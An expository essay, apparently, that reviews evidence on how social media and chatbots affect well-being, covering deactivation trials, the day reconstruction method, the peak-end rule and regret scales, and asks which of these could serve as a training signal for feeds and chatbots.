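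The averages may hide larger effects on some people. Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111 SD, while the estimates for other groups were less than half as large and indistinguishable from zero. On Facebook, the gains were larger among people aged 35 and over. The researchers hadn't planned these comparisons, and the evidence that the four Instagram groups differ is borderline (p = 0.062). These results justify running a trial on young women, but they are a weak basis for treating that group differently in a ranking formula.

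Nicastro (2025), in *No, That Viral Study Doesn't Show You Can Improve Your Mental Health*, reports objections from the psychologist Christopher Ferguson. Ferguson holds that an effect must reach 0.21 SD to stand out from noise and 0.41 SD before people might notice it in daily life. He adds that the three questions are not clinically validated measures of depression or anxiety, and that the weeks before an election reveal little about ordinary use.

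The fixed threshold for noise is hard to defend if noise means chance, because chance errors shrink as samples grow, and a sample this large would rarely produce 0.060 SD by chance. Ferguson's objection is much stronger against errors that all go in the same direction. He is probably right that few people would notice the effect in themselves, but a company choosing between two feeds for a billion users could still care about it. People who were more involved in politics didn't gain significantly more from leaving, so there is no sign that election campaign content caused the effect.

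It is also unclear how far the results apply to other users. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the study, and those who agreed to leave the platform for $25 a week may be the ones who liked it least. Allcott and colleagues weighted their samples, but weighting can't adjust for how much the people who never answered would have missed Facebook.

Even so, the trials were much more informative than the records alone. When the researchers estimated the effects from the same data by ordinary methods, such as comparing heavier with lighter users or following people over time, the estimates were wrong in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign. Training a model to predict well-being from usage records would teach it those errors.

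### Smaller trials and larger effects

Allcott and colleagues found seven earlier trials in which people gave up social media for at least a week. The estimates run from 0.02 SD in a trial with 151 people to 0.47 SD in one with 140. The average, weighted toward the more precise trials, is 0.11 SD.

Meta-analyses, which pool many trials, mostly find about twice that effect. *Am I Happier Without You?* (Liu, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) pooled 20 trials, including trials that only limited use or that added therapy, and found an average improvement of 0.23 SD, though individual estimates range from −0.66 to 1.58. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) pooled ten trials with 1,491 people and found that depression fell by 0.25 SD.

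Ferguson's own meta-analysis of 27 experiments found an average effect of 0.088 SD, which he could not distinguish from zero. *Mountains of Evidence*, an After Babel newsletter article whose authors want to keep children under 16 off social media, objects that analyses like his combine too many kinds of use, outcome and user. It cites another meta-analysis that found an average effect of 0.22 SD.

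Small trials probably account for part of the disagreement. A trial with 100 people can produce a statistically significant result only if its estimate is large, and journals prefer significant results. Liu's and May's teams each tested for this publication bias and found little sign of it, although such tests are weak with only ten or twenty trials. Small trials may also recruit people with more to gain. The only one of May's ten trials that required participants to have symptoms of depression found the largest effect, 0.86 SD.

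Negative results from small trials deserve the same caution. In *Causal effects of social media use on self-esteem, mindfulness, sleep*, Maerevoet, Van de Casteele and colleagues (2025) limited 35 students to 30 minutes of social media a day for two weeks and set no limit for 32 others. Most outcomes changed over time in both groups, and the limit made no detectable difference. But a simple comparison of groups this small can reliably detect only effects of at least about 0.7 SD, more than ten times the Facebook effect.

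The pooled trials are least helpful on the question closest to product design, which is whether people do better with less of a product or with none. Quitting helped more than cutting down in the analysis by Liu and colleagues (0.22 against 0.12 SD) but less in the one by May and colleagues (0.15 against 0.33 SD), and neither difference is statistically reliable.

### Participants know that they have quit

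Trials that ask people to delete Instagram can't use a placebo, as drug trials do, because participants know whether they have deleted it. People who have read that social media is bad for them may expect to feel better without it, and that expectation may lead them to feel better or say they do. They may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly.

The election trials guarded against biased answers in two ways. The control group also took a break, and the three questions about feelings were part of a long survey about politics, so few people would think they were the point of the study. Allcott and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that such biases are small in similar surveys, but they can't rule them out. A bias of only 0.05 SD would account for most of the Facebook effect, and a larger sample wouldn't reduce the bias.

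Many smaller trials add another bias. In six of May's ten trials, the researchers left out participants who hadn't kept to the rules. This undoes the randomization, because those who manage two weeks without Instagram may be people whose lives are going well. Those six trials average 0.33 SD. The four that kept everyone average 0.25 SD, with a margin of error from −0.14 to 0.64.

Meta raised a similar objection to its own research. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) describes filings by American school districts that are suing Meta and other companies. According to the filings, Meta scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen on a study called Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The school districts allege that Meta called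 off further work and declared internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the findings, while a staff researcher insisted that the effect on social comparison was causal. A Meta spokesman said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed.

After Babel adds that the full study was to last a month and that the one-week results came from pilot tests. Project Mercury's results point in the same direction as those of the published trials, but they can't be weighed against them because the accounts of the filings give no sample size or effect size. Meta's excuse about the media narrative was convenient, but participants' knowledge of whether they have quit is a real weakness in such trials. Meta could have tested that explanation with a better design instead of stopping.

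### Two weeks without ChatGPT

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the method to chatbots in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. Between May and July 2026, they studied 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. They randomly assigned 306 participants to abstain for fourteen days and 319 to abstain for one day. Most participants (84%) used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only about 3% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection.

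A browser extension blocked 36 addresses of AI services and checked each participant's list of recent ChatGPT conversations, which also revealed use on other devices. Participants answered five surveys during the trial, along with short daily questions about their mood, who they were with and their work. They received a follow-up survey two weeks after the trial ended.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group (p = 0.028). The fourteen-day group also reported more contact with people in person (0.18 SD) and more social support (0.10 SD), and the gap in daily social contact widened over the two weeks. Time spent working didn't change detectably. Neither did emotional state, measured with questions like those in the Facebook trials, or broader psychological well-being.

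People's own accounts suggest how this could happen. About 8% of the answers to an open question described asking other people for help instead of AI, such as relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. Another 19% described seeking out more company in general, but 42% described little or no change in social life. The loneliness effect was larger among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but it didn't depend on how many minutes a day they used ChatGPT.

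At the follow-up, when everyone was free to use AI again, the fourteen-day group was still less lonely, by 0.16 SD. Its members also felt more competent and more in charge of their lives, by 0.18 SD each, though neither difference had been significant at the end of the fourteen days.

Dropout and rule-breaking make these results less certain than they look. In the one-day group, 26% dropped out before the final survey, against 14% in the fourteen-day group, probably because the first group stood to earn $5.71 for abstaining and the second $80. If the loneliest members of the one-day group left, the trial understates the benefit of abstaining, and if the most sociable left, it overstates it. Zhao and colleagues report that adjusting for dropout gives similar estimates, but the adjustment can use only what people said before they left. Among those who finished, 81% of the fourteen-day group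 kept to the rules, compared with 92% of the one-day group, and such lapses usually make an effect look smaller.

The trial was also small for the effect it found. The researchers chose the sample size to detect effects of 0.3 SD. The reported p-value suggests that a trial this precise would detect a true effect of 0.10 SD only about 60% of the time, and trials with such low power tend to overstate the effects they detect. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, partly funded the trial through a grant but had no role in the design or analysis, and the result would hardly serve its interests.

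The follow-up also gives reason for caution about self-reports. The fourteen-day group reported much less AI use than the other group (0.43 SD). Among the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference in time spent was about a quarter as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The records are noisy and cover only ChatGPT, so the two findings might be compatible. But people who have just abstained for two weeks may also want to believe that it changed them, and this could affect their answers about loneliness too.

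Taken at face value, the trial shows that ChatGPT does no detectable harm to its users' emotional state but makes them a little lonelier. The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because "no significant change" in emotional state partly reflects the size of the trial. At the follow-up, which 442 people answered, emotional state improved by an estimated 0.076 SD, with a margin of error from about −0.07 to 0.22. That estimate is larger than the Facebook effect, which was highly significant in a sample about forty times as big. The verdict therefore depends heavily on both the outcome chosen and the sample size.

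Ratings of single replies are also poorly suited to detecting loneliness. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how long to roast a chicken, gets a correct answer and gives it a thumbs-up. Her hindsight feedback after the meal would be positive too, and she would still endorse the answer a month later. Without the chatbot she would have phoned her mother, but she doesn't regret missing that call because she has no reason to think of it.

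### Trials that hand out chatbots

The reverse experiment assigns people to use a chatbot. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people talk to a version of ChatGPT every day for four weeks, by text or voice and on different kinds of topics. The assigned version made little difference to loneliness by the end. People who chose to use it more were lonelier, but the amount of use wasn't randomly assigned, so it may not have caused the difference. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial couldn't compare using one with not using one.

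Luettgau and colleagues (2025) tested personal advice from a chatbot in a trial with about 2,300 people in Britain. Most participants spent twenty minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with it. Three-quarters of those who received advice later said they had followed it. After two to three weeks, they were on average no better off than people who had chatted with it about hobbies, though good advice could have helped some people while bad advice harmed others. The trial is still encouraging for hindsight feedback, because people who act on advice within weeks soon have an outcome to judge.

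Both results fit the pattern in the deactivation trial. Zhao and colleagues note that other studies lasting a few weeks have also found limited evidence of changes in psychological well-being. But one of the studies they cite, by Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), reports that flattering chatbots make human company feel more effortful and less satisfying, which is again an effect on people's social lives.

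### Why people want money to leave

People may ask for $100 to leave Facebook, even though leaving makes them slightly happier, because they care about things other than their mood. They also use Facebook for news, invitations, second-hand furniture and family photographs, and a person can sensibly accept a slightly worse mood in exchange. The people who quit in 2018, for example, knew less about the news. If this explanation is right, asking for the money is not a mistake, and the price is a better guide to people's considered interests than the well-being index.

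People may also ask for more money because they expect four weeks without Facebook to be duller than they turn out to be. Consistent with this, those who tried it asked for less the next time. But the amount fell by at most 14%, so either this misjudgment accounts for a small part of the $100 or four weeks are too short to correct it.

Weak self-control explains the prices less well than one might expect. In the election trials, people stated their price at least eleven days before the break began. A person with present bias gives no special weight to the pleasure of scrolling that far ahead, so temptation shouldn't raise the price. The prices fit better with an account in which resisting temptation itself takes effort. Participants could log back in at any moment, so they had to resist every evening and might reasonably want to be paid for it.

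Each person may also stay because the others do. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked American college students how much money they would need to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while other students stayed. They then asked what it would be worth to the students if others at their university left too. Real payments were possible in both cases. The table shows the average answers, where zero is the value of staying while everyone else stays.

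| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Stay while others stay | $0 | $0 |
| Leave while others stay | −$59 | −$47 |
| Leave together with the others | +$28 | +$10 |

A student who quits TikTok while classmates stay loses jokes, gossip and plans valued at $59, so each student is better off staying. Yet students would pay, on average, for everyone to quit together. Economists call this a collective trap. These results come from students, who are unusually dependent on what their classmates use. Older users of a video app may have no comparable group on it.

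A trap would distort most of the signals that a company could train on. Engagement and retention would be high because people prefer to stay. Regret would be low because a student whose friends are all on TikTok would have been worse off as the only one to leave. The company would find the problem only by asking users about a world without the product, and it couldn't fix the problem by ranking one student's videos differently.

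Deactivation trials have the same limitation. Nearly all of a participant's friends stay on the platform, so the trials measure the effect of leaving without them. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that the effects could differ if many users left at the same time. The students' answers suggest that the benefit would be larger.

### How large a trial has to be

A company might still hope to use such trials to choose between designs, for instance by giving two groups of users different feeds for a few weeks and comparing their well-being. One advantage over deactivation is that users needn't know which feed they have, so they can't adjust their answers to it. The difficulty is that the test would need a large number of users.

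The rule of thumb of 16 divided by the square of the effect is a rounded version of this formula for the number needed in each of two equal groups:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here d is the true effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false positive at 5% when there is no effect, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance (its "power") of detecting an effect of size d. Since d is squared, an effect half as large requires four times as many people.

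| Effect (SD) | Example | Users per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | Average in the meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues | about 300 |
| 0.10 | Loneliness after two weeks without AI | about 1,600 |
| 0.060 | Emotional state without Facebook | about 4,400 |
| 0.041 | Emotional state without Instagram | about 9,300 |
| 0.006 | A design change a tenth as strong as leaving Facebook | about 436,000 |

The last row is the relevant one for training. Removing Facebook altogether is the most drastic change anyone could make to it, so most changes to a feed, such as a new weight on one survey answer, must have far weaker effects, possibly less than a tenth as large. The election trials paid $20 or more per person for the final survey. At that rate, surveying two groups of 436,000 people would cost at least $17 million for a single change.

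A trial needs fewer people if researchers ask everyone the same questions beforehand, because they can then subtract differences that existed from the start. If people's answers before and after have a correlation of 0.6, the number needed falls by 36%, to about 279,000 per group. Repeated surveys reduce it further, which is how Zhao and colleagues achieved their level of precision with 625 people.

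A company could also use a holdout group to test a whole year's changes at once. If ten changes each improved well-being by 0.006 SD and their effects added up, the total would be 0.06 SD, and 4,400 people per group would be enough to detect it. The company would then know that the changes had helped overall, but not which ones to keep.

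## Feelings at the time and judgments afterwards

Participants in the Facebook and Instagram trials reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the past four weeks. Few people keep count, so they had to reconstruct their answers from memory. According to *SEMA3*, which presents a smartphone tool for daily surveys, people use current experience to answer questions about how they feel right now, and memories of recent events to answer questions about today. When asked about the past month or life in general, they rely more on settled beliefs. A woman who believes that Facebook makes her miserable may therefore report a better month without it than she actually had.

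### Recording how a day felt

In experience sampling, a phone prompts people at irregular moments to record what they are doing and how they feel. If prompted at half past ten, the man with the video app would have reported that he was on his sofa and felt relaxed. Krueger and Schkade (2007), in *The Reliability of Subjective Well-Being Measures*, call this method the gold standard for measuring feelings because it leaves little room for memory and interpretation, but they note that it is expensive and hard to run with large samples.

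The day reconstruction method is a cheaper substitute. Daniel Kahneman and four colleagues introduced it in *A survey method for characterizing daily life experience* (2004), with reports from 909 employed women. The same five researchers explain in *DRM Documentation* (2004) that it builds on time diaries and experience sampling. Participants first divide the previous day into episodes, such as breakfast, the drive to work or a meeting, and note when each began and ended. They then rate how they felt during each one. Reconstructing the whole day first should stop them from reporting only its memorable parts. According to *As cold as a fish?*, a study of personality that uses the method, participants know that they won't have to show the diary to anyone.

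Krueger and Schkade asked 229 employed women in Texas to reconstruct two Wednesdays, two weeks apart. The women described about 14 episodes a day and rated each for feelings such as happy, calm, tense, depressed and angry. One summary of these ratings is net affect, the average of the positive feelings minus the average of the negative ones, weighted by episode length. Another is the U-index (U for "unpleasant"), the share of time in which a person's strongest feeling is negative. The table shows an invented day for the man with the video app, with feelings rated from 0 to 6.

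| Episode | Hours | Happy | Strongest negative feeling | Unpleasant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast | 1 | 3 | tense, 2 | no |
| Commuting | 1.5 | 2 | tense, 4 | yes |
| A long meeting | 2.5 | 2 | angry, 3 | yes |
| Other work | 6 | 3 | tense, 2 | no |
| Dinner and housework | 4 | 4 | depressed, 1 | no |
| Watching videos | 1 | 4 | tense, 1 | no |

He was awake for 16 hours and 4 of them were unpleasant, so his U-index is 25%. The index compares a person's feelings only with each other, so it doesn't matter much whether he tends to give high or low numbers. But it treats mild irritation and rage alike, and it counts only waking hours. If he had skipped the videos and gone to bed an hour earlier, as he meant to, 4 of his 15 waking hours would have been unpleasant. His U-index would have risen to about 27%, so a system trained to lower it for that day would have kept him up.

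Feelings during an activity also don't capture its purpose. According to *New method measures emotional quality of daily experience* (2004), a University of Michigan press release about the original study, people spent 11.5 waking hours a day on the activities they enjoyed least (work, housework and commuting). Few of them would call having a job a mistake. Krueger and Schkade found that life satisfaction was much more strongly correlated with income than net affect was. Experienced and retrospective well-being therefore partly differ, and a company has to decide which it wants before asking which it can measure more accurately.

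### How repeatable the answers are

Krueger and Schkade used the two Wednesdays to check test-retest reliability. The correlation between the first and second answers was 0.64 for net affect, 0.59 for a single question about life satisfaction and 0.50 for the U-index. For household income it was 0.96. If the errors on the two occasions are independent, this correlation estimates

reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

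About 64% of the differences in net affect between the women were therefore stable. The rest came from noise or from real differences between the two Wednesdays, and two reports per person aren't enough to separate these.

Noise weakens an observed correlation, multiplying the true one by the square root of the measure's reliability. If time on an app had a true correlation of −0.30 with a person's usual feelings, a study would find about −0.24 with net affect and −0.21 with the U-index. Averaging four days instead of one would raise the reliability of the U-index from 0.50 to 0.80, if the errors on different days are unrelated. Krueger and Schkade conclude that the measures are probably good enough for most research, particularly for comparing group averages. The measures would therefore suit a holdout comparison between two versions of a feed, but not a formula that depends on how one user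 felt on one evening.

Krueger and Schkade found that depression depended more on who a woman was, while tension depended more on what she was doing. Answers about depression were also slightly more repeatable, with a reliability of 0.60 against 0.54 for tension. A company that chose survey questions only for their reliability might therefore choose the ones whose answers a change to its product is least likely to affect.

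Reconstruction also loses much of the detail that a training signal would need. *A Direct Comparison of the Day Reconstruction Method and the Experience Sampling Method* reports two studies that used both methods on the same moments. The methods agreed well on how people feel on average in a given situation, but poorly on how one person's feelings changed between situations. Preliminary evidence also suggested that people filled in the previous day partly from what they expected a situation to feel like. If so, a man who thinks of videos as a treat could report enjoying last night's even if he was bored by the end. Reconstruction can help a company learn that people generally enjoy videos more than commuting, but it is a poor way to learn which videos this man enjoyed.

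### Why more pain can leave a better memory

*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) tested whether people judge an experience by adding up its moments, in which case another half-minute of pain must make a painful episode worse. In the short trial, each of 32 male students kept one hand in a tub of water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which most still found unpleasant. After up to half an hour of waiting and paperwork, he chose which trial to repeat.

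Twenty-two of the 32 students picked the long trial, which none would have done if they had wanted to minimize pain. Most also said that it had caused less discomfort overall, although it contained all the pain of the short one and more. Their choices correlated strongly with their memory of the discomfort (0.80) and only weakly with which trial they thought had lasted longer (0.16). Most of them could tell which trial was longer, but they didn't use that knowledge when they chose.

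Kahneman and colleagues explain the choices by the peak-end rule, as it is now called. People judge an episode roughly by the average of its most intense moment and its last one, and its length hardly counts (duration neglect). In an earlier experiment, people read discomfort ratings that someone else had supposedly given every five minutes. They judged the series 2-5-8-4 to be much less unpleasant than 2-5-8, although it added five minutes of discomfort. The rule also fits the students who didn't choose the long trial. Among the 21 whose discomfort fell clearly as the water warmed, 17 preferred the long trial. The other 11 felt little or no relief, so the two trials ended about equally badly for them, and they split six to five in favor of the short one.

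The researchers call the preference for the long trial a mistake. They doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have refused it for the sake of a nicer memory. This is convincing for cold water, but less so for a holiday, because people can enjoy the memory of a holiday for years. Wirtz, Kruger, Scollon and Diener (2003) asked students before spring break how they expected to feel, during it how they felt, and afterwards how it had been. The students remembered more good feelings and more bad ones than they had reported on the trip. What they remembered predicted whether they wanted to take a similar trip again, while their feelings on the trip had no direct influence once Wirtz and colleagues controlled for memory.

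A company that judges a survey by how well it predicts return visits will tend to find that remembered enjoyment is a better predictor than enjoyment reported at the time. But we would expect this if people decide whether to return based on memory, even when their memory is wrong.

### A trial in the clinic

Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, used the same method with hospital patients. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The trial randomly assigned 682 patients to the usual procedure or to one in which the doctor left the tip of the tube resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. This is uncomfortable, but less so than the examination before it. Patients didn't know which version they were getting, and they reported their pain every minute on a scale from 0 to 10.

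The last minutes were milder with the longer procedure (1.7 against 2.5), but the worst moments were equally bad. Afterwards, patients who had the longer procedure rated their total discomfort at 4.4 out of 10, against 4.9 for the others. The effect is modest, at about 0.2 SD, but well founded, because the two groups differed only by chance and by how the procedure ended.

The effect on behavior is much less certain. Over the next five years or so, 53% of the patients with the milder ending came back for another colonoscopy, against 48% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for each patient's history, reason for the examination and findings. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak-End Rule* examines the practice as an ethical problem. Coming back can save a patient's life,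 so a less unpleasant memory may well serve the patient's considered interests. That justification would not apply to a video app that improved someone's memory of a dull evening.

### How far the peak-end rule holds

Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) pooled 174 results on the peak-end rule in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*. The combination of peak and end had a correlation of 0.58 with people's later judgments, and duration had almost none. But the average of all the moments did about as well as peak and end, since an evening with a wonderful high point and a good ending usually has a high average too. Among the colonoscopy patients, average pain was a better guide to memory (0.56) than either the worst pain (0.44) or the final pain (0.33) alone. The evidence for duration neglect is therefore stronger than the evidence that people remember only two moments.

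The rule has also had mixed results outside the laboratory. *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!* (Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues, 2025) combined four experience-sampling studies with 1,889 people and about 131,000 reports. Peaks and endings disproportionately influenced how people later judged the period. But the size of the effect depended on whether the question was global or specific, and on whether the researchers looked for peaks among moments, days or weeks. This suggests that better wording can reduce the distortion in surveys.

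The ending of an ordinary day may hardly affect how people judge it. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* describes research with the day reconstruction method in three national samples, where the average feeling, weighted by duration, best predicted how people judged a day. It also cites evidence that peaks and endings lose their influence somewhere between three and seven weeks after an event, as people come to rely more on general knowledge about it. A survey sent after a month falls inside that range, so it could capture either the man's memory of his evening or his opinion of video apps.

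### Two evenings ranked in opposite order

Suppose the man rates his enjoyment from 0 to 10 every ten minutes during two one-hour sessions. The first is steadily pleasant. The second is mostly dull, with one hilarious clip in the middle and a very good one at the end.

| Session | Enjoyment in each ten minutes | Total | Average of peak and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 5 | 35 | 5.5 |
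| Uneven | 3, 3, 9, 3, 3, 8 | 29 | 8.5 |

A system trained on total enjoyment would learn to produce the steady session, while one trained on memory would learn to produce the uneven one, if memory followed the peak-end rule exactly. Training would not reward the second system for improving the dull stretches, since the man will forget them. A feed can't predict which clip will be the last, but an app could suggest a break straight after a very good one. A chatbot has more control over endings because it writes the end of every reply.

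If people instead remember a session by its average moment, which fits the pooled data about as well, then memory and total enjoyment both favor the steady session, which averages 5.8 against 4.8. The two signals would still differ on length. Adding half an hour to the steady session, with enjoyment down to 4, raises the total from 35 to 47 but lowers the average to 5.2 and the average of peak and end to 5. The system trained on total enjoyment would therefore keep the man watching, much as one trained on time spent would, while the system trained on memory would let him stop.

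Here he would choose better by relying on memory, but only because the total leaves out what else he could be doing. Suppose reading in bed would bring him 5 points every ten minutes. If we subtract those points, the one-hour steady session is worth 35 − 30 = 5 and the longer one 47 − 45 = 2. The uneven session is worth 29 − 30 = −1, so he would have been better off reading, yet it could be the evening he remembers most fondly. A sum of momentary feelings is a sensible target only if it covers the whole evening and the next morning.

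### Desire, guilt and mood during media use

Experience sampling can also detect the self-control problems that economists infer from time limits and payments. Hofmann, Baumeister, Förster and Vohs (2012) prompted 205 adults in Germany several times a day for a week and collected 7,827 reports of desires. Participants said how strong each desire was, whether it conflicted with another goal, whether they had tried to resist it and whether they had given in. They gave in to about 17% of all the desires they tried to resist, but to about 42% of those for media such as television, email and social networks.

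People's reports that they tried and failed to resist watching are an attractive signal because they separate viewing people welcomed from viewing they were trying to avoid, while they still remember the difference. Engagement data record both simply as time spent watching. But these reports also depend on what people think they ought to be doing. Someone brought up to believe that television is a waste of time will report more conflict over the same harmless program than someone who was not.

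Reinecke and Hofmann (2016) examined the ambiguity of media use in another sampling study. People use media both to recover from work and to put it off, and those who are procrastinating tend to feel guilty, which reduces their enjoyment. The same comedy clip can therefore be good for a man after he has filled in his tax return and bad for him before. A model given only the clip and his viewing history can't distinguish these cases, but asking him whether he is putting something off might help.

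Other researchers have prompted people repeatedly and compared each person with themselves over time, which removes the lasting differences between heavy and light users. Kross and colleagues (2013) texted 82 young adults five times a day for two weeks. The more a participant used Facebook between two texts, the worse they felt at the second. Beyens and colleagues (2020) collected about 2,150 reports from 63 Dutch teenagers over one week and estimated how scrolling through other people's posts affected each teenager. Afterwards, 46% felt better, 10% felt worse and 44% felt much the same. Valkenburg and colleagues (2021) studied 387 teenagers over three weeks and found that social media use had little or no effect on self-esteem for 88%, a negative effect for 8% and a positive effect for 4%.

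Some of this spread must be noise. Beyens and colleagues had about 34 reports per teenager, which gives each teenager's correlation a standard error of about 0.17. A teenager unaffected by social media could easily appear to have an effect of 0.2 in either direction. Statistical models that pull uncertain estimates towards the group average reduce this problem but can't remove it. A company that wanted to adjust each user's feed to that user's reactions would need many answers from every user, and even the study with about 90 answers per person leaves a standard error of about 0.1. These studies also don't randomize anything, so a bad afternoon may make a teenager both scroll more and feel worse.

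### A year with AI companions

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, followed people for much longer. They surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters, and 439 of them again about twelve months later. Participants reported how large a part the chatbots played in their lives, whether they used them for companionship, and how much they confided in them. They also answered questions about their well-being, including loneliness, mood and satisfaction with life.

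People who used the chatbots intensively at the start were more likely to still be using them, and had come to use them more for companionship and confide in them more. A company that judged satisfaction by retention would count them as its most satisfied customers. But Zhang and colleagues linked lasting involvement, on all three measures, with slightly lower well-being. They suggest that time with chatbots replaces time with other people.

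The links are very small. A user whose involvement at the second survey was 1 SD higher spent 0.17 SD less time with people in person, and 1 SD more time with people was associated with about 0.14 SD higher well-being. Multiplying the two gives a loss of about 0.02 SD in well-being through reduced in-person contact. After accounting for time with people, a direct link of −0.06 SD remains, which is three times as large but not statistically significant (p = 0.074). These figures don't support Zhang and colleagues' claim that lower in-person contact mainly explains the link between chatbots and well-being.

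The panel data also don't establish whether chatbot use came before or after lower well-being. Involvement at the first survey had no significant direct link to well-being at the second, a year later. The negative results depend on answers given in that same second survey, which was the only one to include questions about time with others. A woman whose closest friend moved away between the surveys might, by the second, see fewer people, feel worse and talk to a chatbot in the evenings. Her answers would fit the theory that chatbots displace people, although her loss of company came first. A third and fourth survey would help establish the order of such events, but something else, such as illness, could still have caused all of them.

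Zhao and colleagues' ChatGPT trial is better evidence of causation than the panel because it randomly assigned people to stop using ChatGPT. Those people then spent more time with others. But the trial lasted only two weeks, and most of its participants used ChatGPT for work. The panel ran for a year, and its participants often treat a chatbot as a friend. No trial has yet followed such people for that long.

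### What asking does to the answers

These methods take a lot of participants' time. Reconstructing one day took the women in Texas 45 to 75 minutes, and Krueger and Schkade paid each of them $150 for two days. Comparing two feeds that differ by 0.05 SD would take about 12,800 people in all and cost $640,000 if each were paid $50 for a single day, the rate for the first session. Prompts take less time but interrupt whatever people are doing. Cobb and Gross compare the methods for studying users of products in *Assessing Users' Momentary Experience with the Experience Sampling Method*, and expect reconstruction to be less disruptive because people do it the next day.

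Some people also drop out between surveys, and they aren't a random selection. In the Character.AI panel, 63% of participants were missing from the second survey. Most of the original participants had left the website through which Zhang and colleagues recruited them. Participants who had been happier at the start were less likely to return, as were those who had used the chatbots more intensively. Contented heavy users, the clearest counterexamples to the study's conclusion, were therefore probably the most likely to drop out. Zhang and colleagues adjust for dropout with a statistical model, but they acknowledge that it can't remove bias from causes they didn't measure.

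Missed prompts cause a similar problem within a single day. Suppose a user is upset 20% of the time, and she answers 90% of prompts when calm but only 45% when upset. Then about 11% of her answers (0.09 of 0.81) come from times when she is upset, a little more than half the true rate. Her score would even improve if a change to the app made her too angry to answer.

Asking people how they feel during an experience may also change the experience. Evidence from short laboratory sessions is reassuring. When Kahneman and colleagues repeated the cold-water experiment without asking for ratings during it, 24 of 37 people still chose the long trial. *How we remember the emotional intensity of past musical experiences* cites a study of film clips in which people gave similar overall verdicts whether or not they had rated their feelings throughout. But someone watching a video feed, unlike someone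 in the cold-water experiment, can leave at any time. A question after the thirtieth clip creates a pause, and in Kleinberg and colleagues' model a pause lets the user's reflective self stop watching. For users who answer most prompts, the prompts would then have changed the experience the company wanted to measure.

Practice can also change people's answers. At their second session, the women in Texas split their Wednesday into 14.8 episodes on average, up from 13.2, although they covered the same hours. If an experiment asks both groups the same questions, as the ChatGPT trial did every day, comparing the groups largely cancels out this effect. A company that surveyed only its keenest users every month would have no comparison group.

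## What people regret, in surveys, diaries and chat logs

A man can enjoy an hour of videos, remember it fondly and still think he should have gone to bed. Researchers can't tell from his enjoyment or his memory of it whether he would choose differently, so some ask about regret. They have asked patients about their treatment, phone users about their day and volunteers about the YouTube videos they watched. One team looked for regret that people had expressed to a chatbot unprompted.

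### One question or five statements

The simplest measure is one statement, such as "I regret this choice", with a scale for how far the person agrees. Medical researchers more often use the Decision Regret Scale, which Jamie Brehaut and colleagues published in 2003. Patients say how far they agree with five statements: it was the right decision, they regret the choice, they would make the same choice again, the choice did them a lot of harm, and the decision was wise. Answers run from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). Researchers reverse the answers about regret and harm, so that a high number always means more regret. The scoring rule in *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict* then amounts to

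score = (average answer − 1) × 25

A score of 0 means no regret and 100 means the most possible. Suppose the man whose coffee van needed a new engine fills in the scale. He disagrees that the decision was right or wise (4 each) and strongly disagrees that he would make it again (5). He agrees that he regrets it (2, reversed to 4) and is neutral about whether it harmed him (3). His average is 4, which converts to a score of 75.

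The scale has no standard cutoff. According to *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret*, researchers commonly treat any score above 0 as regret and any score above 25 as important regret. But someone who mildly approves of the decision in all five answers scores exactly 25, and so counts as having some regret. Any claim about how many people regret a choice depends heavily on the cutoff.

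Five statements are more reliable than one. Researchers measure how closely the answers go together with Cronbach's alpha, which has a maximum of 1. *Relationship between decision regret, anxiety, and depression in surrogate decision-makers* cites values from 0.81 to 0.92 for this scale, although *Decision‐Making Readiness and Its Influencing Factors Among Lung Cancer Patients Receiving Chemotherapy* found only 0.40 and urges caution about its own results. If answers to all five statements vary equally and every pair has the same correlation r, then

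alpha = 5r / (1 + 4r)

An alpha of 0.92 implies an r of about 0.70, and the primary care study's alpha of 0.74 implies about 0.36. In this simple case, r is also the reliability of a single statement. A platform that asks only one question about a video, because few users would answer five, may therefore get much noisier answers than the medical studies do.

*Assessing decision regret in caregivers of deceased German people with cancer* points out that Brehaut's team didn't check whether patients gave the same answers twice. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) did, and found a test-retest reliability of 0.71 in *Psychometric Evaluation of the Chinese Version of the Decision Regret Scale*. That is only slightly higher than the 0.64 that Krueger and Schkade found for net affect on two different Wednesdays, even though a past treatment decision doesn't change from week to week.

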